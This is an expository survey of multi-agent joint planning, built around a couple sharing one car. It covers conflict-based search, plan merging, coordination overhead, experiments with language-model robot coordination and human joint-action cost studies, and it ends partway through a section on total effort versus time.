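# Joint planning when each agent's best plan gets in the other's way: coordination costs and the assignment of roles

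## Two good plans that cannot both be carried out

Joint planning is the task of finding one schedule of actions for several agents, each with its own goal. In this literature, an agent is anything that can act in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program that books meetings for its owner. Agents that share nothing can plan independently, but when they share a road, a machine or a table top, one agent's best plan can get in the way of another's. Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence, the branch of AI that deals with systems of many interacting agents, have worked on this problem since the early 1980s.

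Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, illustrate this conflict with a married couple who share one car. The husband wants to get to his workplace and the wife to hers. Each would do best to drive if the other weren't there, but whoever leaves first takes the car, so they cannot carry out both plans. One solution is for him to drive her to work and then go on to his own, though this makes his drive longer than it would be without her.

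The paper gives no distances, so suppose for illustration that the drive from home takes 15 minutes to the wife's work and 20 minutes to the husband's, that the two workplaces are 12 minutes apart, and that a minute in the car is equally bad for the driver and the passenger. The husband is agent 1 and the wife is agent 2.

An agent's *stand-alone plan* is the lowest-cost plan by which it would reach its goal if no other agent were present, and its *stand-alone cost* is the cost of that plan. His is c1 = 20 minutes and hers is c2 = 15 minutes. A *joint plan* is a schedule of actions for all the agents that leads from the starting state to an agreed end state. Here they both get in, he drives to her workplace, she gets out, and he drives on. An agent's *role* is the part of the joint plan it carries out, and its *role cost* is the cost to the agent of that part. His role cost is 27 minutes,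 seven more than driving straight to work. A role can involve little activity and still have a cost. She only sits in the passenger seat and gets out at the right place, but her role cost is the length of the ride in minutes.

### The formal model

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this kind of setting a *state oriented domain* and define it by four elements, S, A, J and c. An *encounter*, a particular meeting of agents within the domain, adds a starting state and a goal for each agent.

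| Symbol | Meaning | In the couple's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | All possible states of the world | Every combination of places where he, she and the car might be |
| A | The list of agents | Husband, wife |
| J | All possible joint plans | He drops her off; she drops him off; one drives and the other calls a taxi; and so on |
| c | A function that gives each joint plan a list of costs, one for each role | Minutes of travel for him and for her |
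| s | The starting state | Both of them and the car at home |
| G1, G2 | Each agent's goal, as a set of acceptable end states | All states with him at his work; all states with her at hers |

A goal in this model is a set of states, any of which satisfies it. If only three places count (home, her work and his work), there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to place the husband, the wife and the car. Nine meet his goal of being at his work, nine meet her goal of being at hers, and three meet both. Those three differ only in where the car ends up: at his work if he drops her off, at hers if she drops him off, and at home if both call taxis. Neither spouse's goal mentions the car, so each prefers one of these end states to another only if it costs less to reach.

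Let c(s → f) be the lowest cost of any plan by which one agent, acting alone, turns the starting state s into the state f, or infinity if no such plan exists. Agent 1's stand-alone cost is the smallest value of c(s → f) over all states f in G1.

An agent either reaches its goal or fails, so getting halfway to the office counts as failure. Zlotkin and Rosenschein treat domains with partial success separately, as *worth oriented domains*. They also exclude goals that refer to another agent's still unknown goal, such as "make sure that she fails, whatever she wants", which does not pick out a fixed set of states. Once her goal is known, though, a spiteful agent can have the well-defined goal of reaching any state outside G2.

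Even when the two goals have states in common, the agents may be unable to reach any of them. If the couple's only means of travel is a car with a single seat, no sequence of trips leads to any of the three shared end states, because whoever arrives first has the car. In other cases, two agents can reach a state that one agent cannot, as when the task is to carry a heavy table. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the number of agents that a goal requires its *parallelism factor*, and set it to infinity when no number of agents would be enough.

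### Who is committed to what

Other researchers use "joint plan" to mean something more demanding. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) contrast ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic act at the same time and are coordinated by the rules of the road, but they are not working as a team. A convoy is closer to a single agent with goals of its own.

An earlier paper, *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990), examines what holds a convoy together. Driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each merely intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he has no idea where B lives, he must give up the goal, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding off. Even if neither driver would do that, the arrangement is fragile. B may pull over with engine trouble, and A may conclude that B now knows the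 way and drive on. Levesque and colleagues therefore add a duty to joint commitment. An agent who privately discovers that the shared goal has succeeded, or has become impossible, must keep trying to make this known until both agents believe it and each knows that the other does.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein require much less. Each of their agents commits only to its own goal and its own part of the combined plan, and the two may do their parts for entirely different reasons. If the wife falls ill at breakfast, the husband has no reason to drive past her workplace, so he takes the direct road and arrives in 20 minutes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe a stronger sense of the term, in which the remaining partner would carry on after the other dropped out. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Levesque and colleagues let an agent refuse its part once it finds that its partner's part is impossible.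 But the two accounts still differ in what the agents want, because the couple have no common goal, only a few end states that happen to suit them both.

### Harmful and helpful side effects

The couple's two stand-alone plans clash because driving to work also takes the car away from home. Jordán and Onaindia (2015), in *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning*, write every action as three lists: the conditions it needs, the conditions it makes true and the conditions it makes false. "Husband drives to his work" needs him and the car to be at home. It makes true that he and the car are at his work, and it makes false that the car is at home. Her stand-alone plan also needs the car to be at home, so his action deprives her of it, though he has no wish to do so.

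The same mechanism can work in an agent's favour. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's weekend version of the example, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and the wife wants to drive to a baseball game. Alone, he would first have to move the car outside. If she leaves for the game before he starts, she clears the garage for him without changing her own best plan.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein take their names for the two cases from work on single planners. In *On the complexity of blocks-world planning*, Gupta and Nau (1992) describe a *deleted-condition interaction*, in which achieving one goal undoes another, and an *enabling-condition interaction*, in which an action done for one goal makes a second goal easier. Their example of the second is a man who needs bread and milk and lives two miles from the bakery and two miles from the dairy. The shops are one mile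 apart, so going for bread brings him closer to the milk. Because both goals are his, he can choose the order that suits him. When the goals belong to two agents, one may do extra work that benefits the other. In task oriented domains, a narrower class in which actions have no side effects, coordination never adds to any agent's work.

How agents can resolve a conflict between their plans depends on what causes it. Jordán and Onaindia start from a general form of the couple's predicament, in which two self-interested agents each have a plan that benefits them most, but a conflict prevents them from carrying out both plans at once. They consider two remedies: an agent can keep its plan and delay some of its actions until the conflict has passed, or it can switch to another of its plans that causes no conflict. Delay reduces a plan's benefit by different amounts for different agents, and some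 would do better to drop the plan than to carry it out late. Waiting works well for something like a narrow bridge, which is free again as soon as the other agent has crossed. It doesn't help the wife if her husband has driven the only car to his office and left it there. She has to switch to another plan, such as calling a taxi, or the two of them have to agree on a trip together.

### The slotted blocks world

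Most of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's worked examples use the *blocks world*, a toy domain in which side effects are easy to count. It is an old test case for planning programs, in which the planner has to rearrange blocks that stand on a table, singly or in stacks. The table usually has room for every block, but in the *slotted* version it has only a limited set of numbered slots, each holding one stack.

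The two actions are "pick up", which takes the top block from a chosen slot, and "put down", which places the block the agent is holding in a chosen slot, on top of any blocks already there. Each action costs 1, and an agent can hold only one block at a time. A goal describes how the blocks should be arranged but not which agent should arrange them. It may be as precise as "the white block is directly on the table at slot 2" or as loose as "the red block is not on the table", which many arrangements satisfy.

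Splitting a move into two actions, picking up and putting down, gives agents more ways to help each other. Suppose a white block sits on a black one and their order must be reversed in the same slot. An agent working alone must set the white block aside, set the black block aside, put the white block back in the slot and put the black one on top. That takes four pick-ups and four put-downs, a cost of 8. Two agents can do it in four actions. The first picks up the white block, the second picks up the black one, the first puts the white block in the slot, and the second puts the black one on top, so each role costs 2.

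As with the car, actions here have side effects. Taking a block off a stack uncovers the one beneath, which another agent may have been waiting for. Putting a block on a stack covers one that another agent may need to move, and with few slots there may be nowhere else to put the block being placed. The narrow table makes collisions between plans much more likely, which is useful for the examples.

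Planning in this world can be hard even though the world is small. Gupta and Nau proved that finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly, though finding some plan is easy. The result holds whether the table is large or limited. When the table is large, the difficulty comes from helpful side effects: several actions may each make a different set of later goals easier, and the planner has to work out which combination gives the shortest plan. So even the stand-alone cost, the simplest quantity in the theory, can take a lot of computation to find. Zlotkin and Rosenschein set that problem aside and study which deals exist and which of them agents would accept.

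### What the model assumes

Zlotkin and Rosenschein state six assumptions:

- Designers build their agents to maximise expected utility, so an agent prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50.
- Each negotiation stands alone: agents cannot make promises about later encounters, and past conduct does not change how others treat them.
- The designers can convert the utilities of different agents into common units.
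- All agents can perform the same actions, and an action costs the same whoever performs it.
- Agents keep their explicit public promises, and others can monitor this and enforce it if necessary.
- Agents have no money or other direct means of compensating one another.

These assumptions suit the machines that Zlotkin and Rosenschein have in mind, which are programs written by different companies to serve different owners. They suit a husband and wife who share a car every morning less well, because the couple would naturally make up for an unfair arrangement on Monday with a better one on Tuesday, and the second assumption rules this out. Zlotkin and Rosenschein admit that the idealised player of game theory is an imperfect model of people, but they think it fits computers well, because a programmer sets the computer's behaviour before the encounter begins.

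The theory assumes that agents cannot pay each other. It depends, however, on one agent being able to compensate another through the division of roles, by taking on more of the joint work so that the other has less to do. No other form of compensation is possible.

When the agents have equal abilities, either can take either role with the same effort. Swapping roles works smoothly in the blocks world, where the goals concern only how the blocks end up, whoever moves them. It takes more care with the couple, because their goals concern where each of them ends up, and if the wife took over every step of her husband's role, she would spend the day at his office.

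## Building a joint plan from the separate plans

Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave aside how agents would compute a joint plan such as the one in which the husband drops his wife at work. The obvious way to build one is to let each agent work out its stand-alone plan, put the plans on one timeline, look for clashes, and repair them one at a time.

### Finding the clashes

Some clashes arise because one agent's action destroys a condition that another agent needs. *From One to Many*, a 2008 workshop paper by Brafman and Domshlak, gives an exact test for this. If an agent plans an action for time t that needs condition p, some action must make p true at an earlier time t′, and no agent's action may make p false between t′ and t. A condition that holds at the outset counts as made true at time 0. For a truck to load a package, for example, the package must already have reached the truck's location,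 and no other truck may have taken it away since.

For the couple, p is "the car is at home", which is true from the start. If he plans to leave at 8:00 and she plans to leave at 8:05, his departure makes p false before she needs it, so her plan fails the test. If both plan to leave at 8:00, both plans fail the test.

To find conflicts over a shared resource, a planner can count the agents that need it in each time unit. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, three agents share a resource, such as a communication line, that serves two users at a time. Agents 1 and 3 need it for two time units each, and agent 2 needs it for three. If all three start at once, three agents need the resource in each of the first two time units, one more than it can serve.

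Moving agents can also collide. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (Lee, Motes and colleagues, 2025) defines two kinds of collision for agents that move in whole time steps. A *vertex conflict* occurs when two agents occupy the same point at the same step, and an *edge conflict* occurs when two agents travel along the same connection between the same two steps. Checking for edge conflicts matters because two robots swapping neighbouring cells collide halfway, even though they are never in the same cell at the same step.

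### Repairing them

When it works, reordering actions is the easiest way to resolve a conflict between plans. The couple can avoid their weekend conflict if the wife leaves for her baseball game before the husband starts his carpentry.

The agents can solve the problem of the communication line by waiting. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's schedule, agents 1 and 2 start immediately and agent 3 waits for two time units, each at a cost of 1. No schedule has less total waiting, because nobody can finish before time 2 and until then three agents want two places. Agents 2 and 3 could share the waiting, though, if agent 2 stopped after one unit to let agent 3 in and returned later. Each would then wait one unit, and the whole group would still finish by the same time as before.

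Sometimes a repair removes actions, as when two agents reverse a pair of stacked blocks and neither has to set a block aside.

None of these repairs gets the couple to work. Adding a return trip doesn't help either, because if the husband drives the car back, he is no longer at work. The couple need an action that is in neither stand-alone plan, such as calling a taxi or riding as a passenger.

If the wife learns that the car will be gone, she can find the taxi by planning again on her own. She can't find the lift that way, because it works only if her husband changes his route as well.

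### Merging plans or planning together

Researchers call the repair of finished plans *plan merging*. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (de Weerdt and Clement, 2009) distinguishes it from coordination before planning and coordination during planning.

Merging leaves each agent free to plan as it likes and to reveal little until the end. It can also save computation, since each agent solves a smaller problem. But it can miss joint plans that require something neither agent would do alone, like the lift. It can also miss a good combination of second-best plans if each agent submits only its best plan. Some methods reduce this second risk by merging several plans for the same goal.

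Coordinating during planning lets agents adjust their plans earlier. In *partial global planning*, one agent shares part of its plan with another. The second agent adds this to its own picture of what everyone is doing, looks for improvements such as dropping duplicated work, and sends back a revised plan that the others may accept, reject or change. Meanwhile, the agents carry out the first steps of their plans.

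Agents that coordinate before planning rely on *social laws*, conventions that everyone follows. Because drivers keep to one side of the road, they need almost no coordination with oncoming cars. Agents usually find plans quickly under such laws, but not the best ones. A household rule that the wife has the car on weekdays would prevent the morning clash, but the husband would take a taxi every day, even when a lift would suit both better.

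At the other extreme, a single planner can treat all the agents as one agent. It can in principle find any joint plan, including the lift, but it may run out of time or memory first because the number of combined actions grows so quickly with the number of agents. It also has only the information the agents give it, and de Weerdt and Clement list privacy and autonomy among the main reasons why agents plan for themselves.

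### Conflict-based search

For route finding there is a method that plans for one agent at a time and still finds the cheapest joint plan. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015), in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding*, consider agents on a map who must each get from a start to a goal without colliding. In each time step an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or waits, and either costs 1 until the agent has reached its goal for good. The aim is to minimise the total over all agents. The search proceeds as follows:

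1. Find a shortest path for each agent as if the others were not there.
2. Go through the paths step by step until two agents clash. If none do, stop and return the paths.
3. If agents 1 and 2 are both in cell v at time t, make two copies of the problem. In one copy, forbid agent 1 to be in v at time t. In the other, forbid agent 2 to be there.
4. In each copy, find a new shortest path for the agent with the new prohibition, which must also obey any earlier ones. Leave the other paths alone and add up the costs.
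5. Take the cheapest copy that is still unexamined and return to step 2.

The copies form a branching tree, and each copy is a *node*. In a small example on a grid of five columns and five rows, agent 1 crosses from left to right along the middle row, and agent 2 crosses from bottom to top along the middle column. Each has exactly one shortest path, which takes four steps, and both reach the centre cell (3,3) at step 2.

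| Node | Prohibition | Agent 1's path | Agent 2's path | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | None | (1,3) (2,3) (3,3) (4,3) (5,3) | (3,1) (3,2) (3,3) (3,4) (3,5) | 4 + 4 = 8, with a clash |
| Left | Agent 1 not in (3,3) at step 2 | (1,3) (2,3) (2,3) (3,3) (4,3) (5,3) | As in the root | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Right | Agent 2 not in (3,3) at step 2 | As in the root | (3,1) (3,2) (3,2) (3,3) (3,4) (3,5) | 4 + 5 = 9 |

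Going around the centre would take six steps, so the shortest way to obey the prohibition is to wait for one step. This raises the total number of steps from 8 to 9. The extra step is the *coordination overhead*, the amount by which the joint plan's total exceeds that of the two separate plans.

Two properties of the search guarantee that 9 is the minimum. First, the split in step 3 never loses a valid solution, because at most one agent can be in the centre at step 2, so every valid pair of paths obeys at least one of the two prohibitions. Second, a node's cost is never higher than that of any valid solution that obeys its prohibitions, because each agent's path in the node is the shortest one that obeys them. So when the lowest-cost remaining node has no clash, no valid solution can have a lower cost.

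The left and right nodes both cost 9, so the program needs a rule for ties. Sharon and colleagues prefer the node with fewer remaining clashes, and after that the node the program created first. Here neither node has a clash, so the program returns the left one, and agent 1 waits because it came first in the list. If the agents had been numbered the other way round, agent 2 would have waited. Which agent waits doesn't matter to Sharon and colleagues, who assume that the agents are fully collaborative and care only about the total cost. Two agents with separate interests would still need a fair way to divide the burden.

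When a problem has no solution, the search can go on adding prohibitions forever. This happens, for example, when two agents have to change places in a corridor too narrow for them to pass. Sharon and colleagues recommend first running a separate test to find out whether a solution exists.

A cruder alternative is to rank the agents. The first agent takes its best path, the second plans around the first, and so on. This is fast, but a fixed ranking can fail on a problem that has a solution. Suppose agent 1 ranks first and its goal is in the middle of a corridor that agent 2 must pass through. Agent 1 stops there and blocks the way, although both could have reached their goals if it had let agent 2 through first.

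Lee and colleagues tested a version of conflict-based search that responds to a clash by ranking the two agents, so that one must give way to the other everywhere. As the number of agents grew, it tended to solve more problems than the version that only bars an agent from one cell at one moment. When both versions found a solution, the ranking version's paths were worse.

### What makes joint planning hard

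An agent on a grid can move in four directions or wait, so it has up to five options at each step. Twenty agents together have up to 5^20 combinations, about 95 trillion, for the first step alone. Conflict-based search avoids listing them, but it has to split the search again for each clash it resolves. It works well when resolving a few clashes is enough to produce a joint plan, and badly when agents can clash in many different ways.

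Sharon and colleagues give one small example where conflict-based search examines fewer positions than a search over pairs of positions, and another where it examines more. In the first, two mice can each choose among m equally short ways to a junction that both must pass through. Conflict-based search examines 2m + 14 positions, while the search over pairs examines m² + 3 pairs, so with ten ways the counts are 34 and 103. In the second, two agents cross an open area, each has four shortest paths, and all 16 pairs of paths conflict. Conflict-based search examines 54 positions, and the search over pairs examines 8 pairs.

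They found the same pattern on maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*. Of the three methods they compared, conflict-based search did best on a map full of narrow corridors and worst on one with wide open spaces. To handle the bad cases, they count the clashes between two agents and, when the count passes a set limit, merge the two into one "meta-agent" whose paths the program plans jointly. A similar step would let a planner find the couple's lift, since the planner would then consider both spouses' actions together.

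Brafman and Domshlak measure how closely agents are coupled, for planning in general and not just for routes. They start by dividing each agent's actions into internal and public ones. An internal action involves only conditions that no other agent's actions need or change, and every other action is public. In the couple's case, getting dressed is internal and driving away in the car is public. They then define two measures:

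- **Coordination points per agent (δ):** how many public actions the busiest agent must have in its plan, in the solution that keeps this number as low as possible.
- **Tree-width of the interaction graph (ω):** how tangled the web of influence between agents is. The graph links two agents if an action of one can create or destroy a condition that the other needs. If the links form a simple chain or a star, the tree-width is 1 however many agents there are. It grows as the links form a denser mesh.

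Their algorithm first tries to solve the problem with one public action per agent, then with two, and so on. Each time, it looks for a choice of public actions and times that fits together across agents, and checks that each agent can fill the gaps with internal actions. The number of choices open to one agent follows from their formula. With k agents, a public actions to choose from and at most δ coordination points each, it is the sum, for d from 1 to δ, of C(kδ, d) × a^d, where C(kδ, d) is the number of ways to pick d of the kδ possible times. For five public actions it gives these figures:

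| Coordination points per agent (δ) | Choices with 10 agents | Choices with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 4,850 | 19,700 |
| 3 | 518,525 | 4,322,050 |

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the choices by two to about eight, while adding one coordination point multiplies them by roughly a hundred or more. Brafman and Domshlak prove that if both measures stay fixed, the extra work of planning for many agents instead of one grows only polynomially with the number of agents. It doesn't increase with the length of the agents' plans. A truck may make a hundred moves between loading and unloading, but only the loading and unloading involve other agents.

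The guarantee is for the worst case, applies only to cooperative agents, and helps only if each agent's own planning problem is manageable.

How tangled the problem is also depends on how agents phrase their promises. Suppose ten trucks can bring crates to one crane and otherwise don't affect each other. If the crane announces only that it needs a crate by noon, the planner has to consider all ten trucks together to see whether one will bring it. If the crane names truck 4 and a delivery time, the planner can check each truck against the crane separately. Naming the truck and time gives the crane more possible announcements to choose from, but it can reduce the relevant tree-width from about the number of agents to 1.

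In some tasks, agents have no separate plans to start from. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Transportation* (Zhou, Bode and Hunt, 2026) extends conflict-based search to robots that must carry large loads together. The robots travel separately to their places around the load, wait until the last one arrives, and then move as a single large body. The program has to choose teams and routes together, because a team that looks best by distance may cause a traffic jam. The number of possible teams quickly becomes too large to list, so the program fills the places in a team one robot at a time, which prunes most of the search.

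### How far route finding has come

*The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) reports that programs can now find optimal routes for the low hundreds of agents and good but not optimal routes for thousands. It also shows that part of the overhead comes from the standard model, in which all agents move in equal time steps along grid lines.

In the grid example, agent 1 waits a full step because the model allows no shorter wait. If the agents are discs with radius r, measured in cell widths, then by Combrink and colleagues' geometry agent 1 needs to wait only 2√2 × r steps. For a radius of a tenth of a cell, that is about 0.28 steps, so the total would be about 8.28 instead of 9.

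However, finer timing by itself helps little. Most of the gain comes from the extra moves, such as diagonals, that a model with continuous time allows. Together, finer timing and extra moves cut the plan's cost by at least 5% on average on narrow maps and 17% on maps with open spaces. Making the grid twice as fine recovers less than 3%. *Conflict-Based Search for Multi Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2026) gives an exact method for agents whose actions take different amounts of time, which addresses a related limit of the standard model.

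### When language models make the plans

Language models can write a plan for an agent from a plain-language description, but plans written separately can still conflict. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2026) describes a repair loop for two models that plan routes on a simulated road network. The models exchange tentative paths, and a separate program checks them for collisions. If it finds one, it sends the place and time to one of the models, which replans while the other keeps its path. Conflict-based search would consider replanning either agent's path. The loop tries only one, so the pair may end up with a long detour where a short wait by the other agent would have been enough.

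Rastogi (2026), in *Tensor-Coord*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a similar task with more robots. The model planned each robot's delivery route separately. A program then detected clashes and turned them into written instructions, such as to avoid a certain cell at a certain step, and the model replanned for up to five rounds. All runs with two robots ended without a clash, compared with 80% with three, 60% with four and 20% with five. Each figure comes from only five runs, so 20% is a single success. In one run the number of clashes went from 10 to 14 to 16 before it reached zero, because robots that avoided one collision moved into another. Conflict-based search can go back to an earlier branch when this happens, but Rastogi's loop cannot.

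Rastogi's way of detecting clashes is less convincing. It looks for patterns in a table of each robot's action at each step. The table leaves out the robots' positions, so two robots that make the same moves may collide or never meet, depending on where they start. The score meant to measure how much coordination a problem needs also falls from 3.40 with two robots to 2.48 with five, even though the success rate drops sharply. Comparing the robots' positions step by step would be simpler and exact.

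Repair can also make results worse when there is little to fix. *LatticeMind* (2026) compares groups of language-model agents with and without a step that reconciles their outputs. The step raised scores by 13 percentage points on both a calendar-scheduling test and a planning test, but lowered them by 7 points on a travel-planning test that a single agent already solved almost perfectly. Each test had only 10 to 15 tasks, so these differences amount to one or two tasks.

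Agents can also settle each clash without discussing it. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six robots on a 20 × 20 grid with as many goals as robots. Each robot had its own copy of the same language model, which ranked the goals independently, and the robots exchanged rankings once. When two robots chose the same goal, each model separately named the robot that should get it. If the answers differed, the models tried once more, and if they still differed, the program picked a robot at random.

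The usual alternative is to give the goal to the robot with the lowest number. Conflict-based search breaks ties in a similar way, but this rule applies even when the options are not equally good. In one of their examples, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. Under the lowest-number rule, robot 1 gets G, robot 2 goes to H, and the team finishes after 8 steps. If robot 2 gets G and robot 1 goes to H, the team finishes after 5, even though robot 1 is closer to G.

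Seven small open-weight models produced 8,511 clashes over 3,500 trials, and five models agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of them. With every model, teams finished on average 0.28 to 2.76 steps sooner than under the lowest-number rule. The best two models, both versions of Google's Gemma 4, came within about 0.6 steps of the best possible assignment, which averaged 13.17 steps.

Agreement could not make up for poor separate plans, though. Robots using Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, agreed on 95.9% of their clashes, about as often as those using the smaller Gemma model. But their initial rankings led to 1,497 clashes, more than twice as many as with either Gemma model, and they took 15.37 steps on average.

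## Costing each agent's role

Conflict-based search returns the plan with the lowest total cost. The husband and wife also need to know each person's share of that cost, because a plan with a low total can still put all the extra work on one of them.

### What goes into a role cost

Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave open what a role cost measures, as long as an agent with no role pays 0. The measure depends on the domain, and their examples differ a good deal:

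| Domain | What an agent pays for | What is free |
|---|---|---|
| Slotted blocks world | 1 for each pick-up or put-down | Waiting for the other agent's move |
| Delivery between warehouses | 1 for each container loaded or unloaded, plus the distance driven | Renting a truck |
| Shared resource, such as a communication line | 1 for each time unit of waiting | Using the resource |

An agent in the blocks world doesn't mind waiting, while an agent that needs the communication line minds nothing else.

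In the delivery domain, a truck holds five containers. Suppose agent 1 has to send two containers to a warehouse 10 units away, and agent 2 has to send three containers along the same road. If they work separately, agent 1's cost for loading, unloading and driving is 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 and agent 2's is 3 + 3 + 10 = 16, for a total of 30. If they share one truck, the total is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20, so the coordination overhead is 20 − 30 = −10. If agent 1 drives and each agent handles its own containers, agent 1's cost is still 14 and agent 2's falls to 6.

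Acting alongside someone also brings costs that a list of actions leaves out. Curioni, Voinov and colleagues (2022), in *Human adults prefer to cooperate even when it is costly*, list several from earlier research on people. Partners have to keep each other's tasks in mind, predict what the other will do and check whether it happens. They have to coordinate their movements in time and space, as when two people carry a box. They may also move less efficiently to make their intentions clear to each other. These all belong to the role cost, because an agent incurs them while carrying out the plan.

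### The couple's two plans

She could drive him to work instead of him driving her. He would get out after 20 minutes, and she would continue for another 12.

| Plan | His cost | Her cost | Total | His overhead | Her overhead | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone plans (impossible together) | 20 | 15 | 35 | – | – | – |
| He drops her off and drives on | 27 | 15 | 42 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
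| She drops him off and drives on | 20 | 32 | 52 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

The passenger takes the direct route in both plans, so the driver bears all the overhead. The overhead is smaller when he drives because her workplace is nearer home and less of a detour for him. Each would still rather be the passenger.

These figures assume that a minute in the passenger seat is as bad as a minute at the wheel. If the wife can read on the way and counts a passenger minute as half a driving minute, her ride counts as 7.5 minutes and the total falls to 34.5, slightly below the 35 for the stand-alone plans. If the couple count only the minutes that a car is running, the lift takes 27 and the two separate drives take 35. The same trip can therefore count as a burden or a saving, depending on what they measure. A taxi raises a similar problem, because the couple would have to convert its fare into minutes to compare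 it with the lift.

### Three quantities called "coordination cost"

The phrase "coordination cost" can refer to any of these:

- **One agent's overhead** is its role cost minus its stand-alone cost. When he drives, it is 7 for the husband and 0 for the wife.
- **The group's overhead** is the sum of the agents' overheads, here 7.
- **The cost of reaching agreement** is what the agents spend on finding and settling the plan. For people it is mostly time and attention. For programs it consists of messages, rounds of bargaining and computation.

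When Zlotkin and Rosenschein write of "a certain burden to the coordination", they mean the husband's longer drive, which is one agent's overhead. The group's overhead can be smaller. If the wife counts each minute as a passenger as half a minute, his overhead is still 7 but hers is −7.5, so the group's is −0.5. A small or negative total isn't enough to determine whether both agents would agree to the plan, because it doesn't show who bears the extra work.

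Zlotkin and Rosenschein measure an agent's benefit from a deal as its stand-alone cost minus its expected role cost, and neither figure includes the cost of negotiating. They treat negotiation effort as a matter for whoever designs the bargaining rules, and they list simplicity among the qualities of good rules, meaning that agents should need little computation and few messages. Rules that give agents no reason to manipulate also save effort, because agents don't have to outguess each other.

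For the couple, the cost of discussion can easily outweigh the other costs. The two ride-sharing plans differ by ten minutes in total, so if the husband and wife each spend five minutes discussing which to choose, picking the better one saves them no time overall. They also lose the time spent on discussion if they fail to agree.

If the same discussion settles the arrangement for five mornings, the time spent on it falls to two minutes a morning for the pair. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model excludes this saving because it treats each negotiation separately.

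### Waiting for a shared resource

The communication line, with room for two agents and needs of two, three and two time units, shows how plans with the same group overhead can burden different agents. Each agent's stand-alone cost is 0, so its overhead equals its waiting time. Three of the possible schedules are:

| Schedule | Agent 1 waits | Agent 2 waits | Agent 3 waits | Total waiting | Last agent finishes at |
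|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 go first | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agents 1 and 3 go first | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Agents 2 and 3 take turns at the start | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

No schedule can finish before time 4, because the agents need seven units of use and the line provides two per time unit. If agent 2 waits, the schedule finishes at time 5. Agents 1 and 3 finish at time 2, and agent 2 then uses the line alone for three units while the other place is empty.

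Waiting costs 2 whether agent 2 or agent 3 does it, even though the line would be free sooner if agent 3 waited. Agent 3 therefore has no reason of its own to volunteer. If the earlier finish matters to someone, such as the owner of the line, the cost function has to include it. Experiments have had trouble determining whether people try to minimize total cost or finishing time.

### What people minimise when they act together

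People rarely state what a joint plan costs them, but researchers can infer how they weigh the costs from the plans they choose. In *Rationality in Joint Action*, Török, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2019) had 12 pairs of strangers move a picture of a ball across a touch screen lying flat between them. A wall with two gaps divided the screen. One player dragged the ball to a gap, and the other dragged it from there to the goal.

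Barriers on the screen made the routes differ in length. The player who started chose the gap, which fixed the distance for both players. Each player started 80 trials. The two were not allowed to communicate. In a separate experiment, 24 people did both halves of the task alone.

| Type of trial | Choice counted | Pairs | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nearer gap gives the shorter total route | Nearer gap | 85% | 88% |
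| The farther gap gives the shorter total route | Farther gap | 97% | 80% |
| Both gaps give the same total | Farther gap | 79% | 33% |

Most of the starting players' choices minimised the pair's total effort, even when this meant a longer route for themselves. When the totals were equal, they usually took the longer part themselves. Players who cared only about their own effort would always have chosen the nearer gap, and players who cared only about their partner's effort would always have chosen the farther one.

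The pattern held in a further experiment in which only one of the two partners ever chose, so people probably weren't taking on extra work in the hope that their partner would do the same later. The trials with equal totals came out in opposite directions in the two experiments. They should have come out the same if people had ignored their partner and planned the whole route as if they were alone. The participants may have been trying to look helpful, though. Of the 24, seven guessed that the experiment was about cooperation and eight that it was about helping.

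In a later experiment, neither player could plan the whole route alone. Török, Stanciu and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Joint Action Costs*, gave each of 60 pairs a screen with a solid wall down the middle and a circle and a square on each side. One player dragged a shape back to base, and the partner then had to fetch the matching shape on the other side. The pair's total cost was the sum of the distances to the two matching shapes.

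Participants chose the shape with the lower total 77% of the time. A chooser who considered only their own distance would have done so in 66% of trials, because the shape that was better for the chooser often had the lower total too. The weights people gave to each distance are more informative. On average they gave about 0.56 to their own distance and 0.44 to their partner's, which was not reliably different from equal weights. In their first five choices, the weights were 0.73 and 0.27.

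Weights like these could change which of the couple drives. Compared with riding as a passenger, driving adds 7 minutes for the husband and saves his wife 17. With weights of 0.56 on his time and 0.44 on hers, her saving counts for 7.5 and his extra time for 3.9, so he drives. With the weights from the first five choices, her saving counts for 4.6 and his extra time for 5.1, so he narrowly prefers to be driven. The experiment measured centimetres on a screen, so this example only illustrates how much the weights can matter.

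Equality had little effect on participants' choices. They chose the option with the more equal distances 47.5% of the time, which is close to chance. In the 6,682 trials where the more equal option and the option with the lower total differed, they chose the lower total 76.6% of the time. The costs were small, and Török and colleagues expect that larger costs might make people more selfish, and that larger differences between partners might make them care more about fairness.

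### Total effort or time

In both experiments the partners acted one after the other, so the route that was shorter in total was also quicker, and neither partner could start the next trial until both had finished. People who only wanted to finish quickly would therefore have made largely the same choices as people who wanted to save the pair effort.

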